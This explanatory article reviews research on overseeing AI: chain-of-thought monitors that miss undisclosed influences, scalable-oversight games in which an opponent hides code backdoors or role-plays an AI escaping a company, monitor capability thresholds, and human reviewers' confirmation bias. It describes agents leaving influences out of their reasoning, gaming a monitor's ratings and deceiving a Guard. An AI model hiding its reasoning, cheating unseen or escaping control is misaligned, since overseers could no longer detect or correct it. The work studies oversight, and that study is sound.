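*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model reveals what influenced it when it has to write out its reasoning to solve a problem. The experiments used difficult prediction tasks and four models from the Qwen and Gemma families. A chain of thought counted as necessary if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the same answer without one.

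In one task, models diagnosed patients from their symptoms, test results and personal details. The researchers removed a detail and measured how the answers changed. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses that needed a chain of thought, and one clinical detail influenced at least 24%. The models almost never mentioned either influence.

Bürger and colleagues suggest that reasoning can be necessary for one part of a task but not for another. A model might have to convert laboratory values into familiar units in writing, but account for the patient's age without writing anything. The same could be true of misbehavior. An agent may need thousands of words of reasoning to complete a project but none to favor one supplier.

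The researchers expect monitoring to become reliable when the influence itself takes many consecutive steps of computation to work out, but they haven't tested this. Their tasks were also harmless, and the models may have treated mentioning a patient's sex in a diagnosis as unimportant.

*Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) found a similar pattern in models nudged toward certain behavior. The monitor correctly passed 97% to 99.8% of the cases with no nudge, but in some settings it detected few of the cases where the nudge had worked, because the chain of thought rarely showed the influence. A more capable monitor reading the same text would probably do little better.

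The remedy has to come from changing the agent, and Fu and colleagues tried three ways of training models to describe what influenced them. In two, the model learned from a copy of itself that had extra guidance about what to describe. In the third, its reward depended on another model's assessment of its reasoning. All three generally improved the scores. But rewarding a chain of thought for how a monitor rates it could also teach a model to write whatever the monitor rates highly, and OpenAI tries to avoid putting strong training pressure directly on the chain of thought.

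### Games between overseers and opponents

None of these evaluations shows how detection changes as agents pull ahead of their monitors. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied this with games between an overseer, which they call the Guard, and an opponent that tries to defeat it, which they call Houdini. They played many models against each other in both roles and gave each model an Elo rating for each role. Elo ratings come from chess, and the difference between two ratings predicts who will win:

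P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating) / 400))

A Guard with the same rating as its opponent wins half the time. One rated 200 points lower wins 24% of the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins 9%.

These ratings measure skill at one game. To measure general ability, Engels and colleagues used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. They propose that skill at a game stays flat until a model is capable enough to play it, then rises linearly with general ability, and levels off once more ability no longer helps. A simple counting game fit this pattern well. Players took turns adding between one and four to a total, and whoever reached 21 won. Once models had worked out the perfect strategy, more general ability gave them no further advantage.

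The four oversight games were more complicated. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify one hidden enemy. In Debate, a judge hears two models argue for opposite answers. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a flaw in a program that another model inspects. In Wargames, one model plays an AI trying to escape from a company and another plays its monitor, while a third narrates the results.

| Game | Guard's rating as general ability rises | Houdini's rating as general ability rises | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
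|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Rises faster than Houdini's | Rises | 13.5% |
| Debate | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Almost flat | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

The gap in the last column is in general ability. A judge that guessed would win half the time in Debate, so the Debate figure is less impressive than it looks next to the others.

The success rates are for nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks an even stronger one. Every check has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the individual chances. Whether adding steps helps depends on how the game is balanced.

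For example, suppose that both sides' ratings rise by one point for every point of general ability, and that the Guard has a 400-point advantage when the two are equally capable. If the Guard is 400 points less capable than the model it checks, a single check succeeds 50% of the time. Splitting that gap into two steps of 200 points gives each check a 76% chance of success and the whole chain a 58% chance. If the Guard has no advantage at equal ability, a single check has a 9% chance of success and the two-step chain has a 6% chance.

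The Backdoor Code results show a distinction between competence and deception, similar to the earlier one between understanding a request and refusing it. More capable models won more often as Houdini because they more often produced a flawed program that worked as intended, a kind of gain that has a limit. Once they had produced such a program, they were no better than weaker models at hiding the flaw from the Guard.

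The games leave out much of real oversight. The models behaved deceptively because they were instructed to, and acting out an escape is very different from carrying one out. The hidden flaws were simpler than real ones and often obvious to people. The debaters always opposed each other, although capable models might cooperate to fool the judge. The estimates for nested oversight treat each step as independent, so they don't account for one mistake making the next more likely.

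The games also don't separate the causes of a miss. Since they used ordinary language and code, few Guards can have lost because they couldn't read the text. The results mostly reflect judgment and persuasion, and they don't show how a weak Guard would do against an opponent that wrote in cipher.

### Relative gaps and absolute thresholds

A monitor can be too weak because it is too far behind the agent it watches, or because it falls below the absolute level of capability needed to understand the evidence. If only the absolute level matters, a monitor that reaches it works however capable the agent is. For example, an adult who can read a bank statement can spot a payment to the wrong account, whether a clerk or a brilliant mathematician made it.

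The lines that Engels and colleagues fitted can help tell these cases apart. Let g be the Guard's general ability and Δ the amount by which the opponent exceeds it. If each side's rating in the game is a starting value a plus a slope m times its general ability, then:

Guard's advantage = (a_G − a_H) + (m_G − m_H) × g − m_H × Δ

If the two slopes are equal, the middle term disappears and the result depends only on the gap, whereas if the opponent's slope is zero, it depends only on the Guard's own ability. Debate and Wargames are close to this second case, so a better monitor would help there even if the agent improved just as much. In Backdoor Code, the Guard's slope is almost flat, so a more capable Guard gains little and the result depends mostly on how capable the opponent is.

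OpenAI's comparison of monitors can't establish whether detection depends on the monitor reaching a threshold of capability or on the gap in capability between monitor and agent. Every monitor watched the same agent, so a more capable monitor also had a smaller gap. A tester could separate the two explanations by running the same monitors on two agents of different ability. If detection depends on a threshold, each monitor will detect both agents at the same rate. If it depends on the gap, matching the detection rate on the stronger agent will require a more capable monitor.

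If a monitor's performance depends on the capability gap between it and the agent, the developer has to upgrade the monitor every time the agent improves, and the cost of monitoring will rise with the cost of the agents. If the monitor only has to be above a fixed level of capability, the developer can find the cheapest monitor above that level and keep it for years.

A monitor probably needs only a certain level of capability to read what an agent writes. Once it can read plain English or a well-known cipher, a smarter agent using the same language is no harder to read. But agents can start to write differently, as GPT-6 Astra did with its more compressed style, and this can change that level. Resisting persuasion is more likely to depend on the gap in capability between monitor and agent, because a more capable agent can make better arguments for the same action. Judgment may be somewhere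 in between. Noticing a missing safety check takes the same knowledge whoever left it out, but a more capable agent may find subtler ways to cheat.

A developer therefore can't choose a monitor by its capability index score alone. The developer needs to test the monitor on transcripts with known examples of each kind of misbehavior that matters to them, and repeat the tests when the agent's writing or abilities change.

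### Human reviewers

People's ability to review stays roughly fixed while models improve. If oversight only requires reviewers to meet some threshold of ability, humans can remain useful for a long time, but if it depends on the gap in ability between reviewer and model, they will become steadily less effective.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested people as the weaker party. In their first study, 192 participants answered questions in fields they didn't know well, with help from a version of GPT-4 that got 75% of the questions right. They knew the model was usually but not always right. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers.

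Reading both arguments didn't improve accuracy overall, but it did help when the model was wrong, which is the case that matters most for oversight. A reviewer who always accepted the model's answer would be right 75% of the time but catch none of its errors. As a monitor, that reviewer would have a true positive rate of zero and therefore score zero.

In the second study, participants checked the model's longer answers by searching online, and some also received research guidance from the model. Both groups became more confident in its answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. The participants could read the evidence and had time to examine it, so plainer wording would probably not have helped much. The researchers suspect confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that supports existing beliefs.

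More persuasive models can make judges less accurate. Recchia and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Khan and others in which a model argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. Judges agreed more often with stronger models, so their accuracy fell.

Earlier research had been more encouraging. In a 2022 study by Bowman and others, people working with a model answered difficult questions better than either alone. When Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the data, they found that people may simply have answered the questions they knew and trusted the model on the rest. On factual questions, people who talked with the model for more than one turn were less likely to be right. The longer conversations may not have been the cause, since people may have asked more about the questions they found hardest.

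A person who answers the questions they know and defers to a model on the rest adds less as the model improves. Suppose the person knows the answers to 30% of the questions, and the model is as accurate on those questions as on the rest. The person raises accuracy from 70% to 79% when the model is right 70% of the time, but only from 95% to 96.5% when it is right 95% of the time.

Vaccaro and others reviewed 106 experiments and found a similar pattern. People and AI together usually did better than either alone when the people were better at the task, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Most of these experiments measured whether the team got the right answer, not whether a person could catch an AI behaving badly. A reviewer who lowers average accuracy might still catch a few serious failures. To find out, testers would have to report how often reviewers overrule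 the model when it is wrong, separately from how often they overrule it when it is right.
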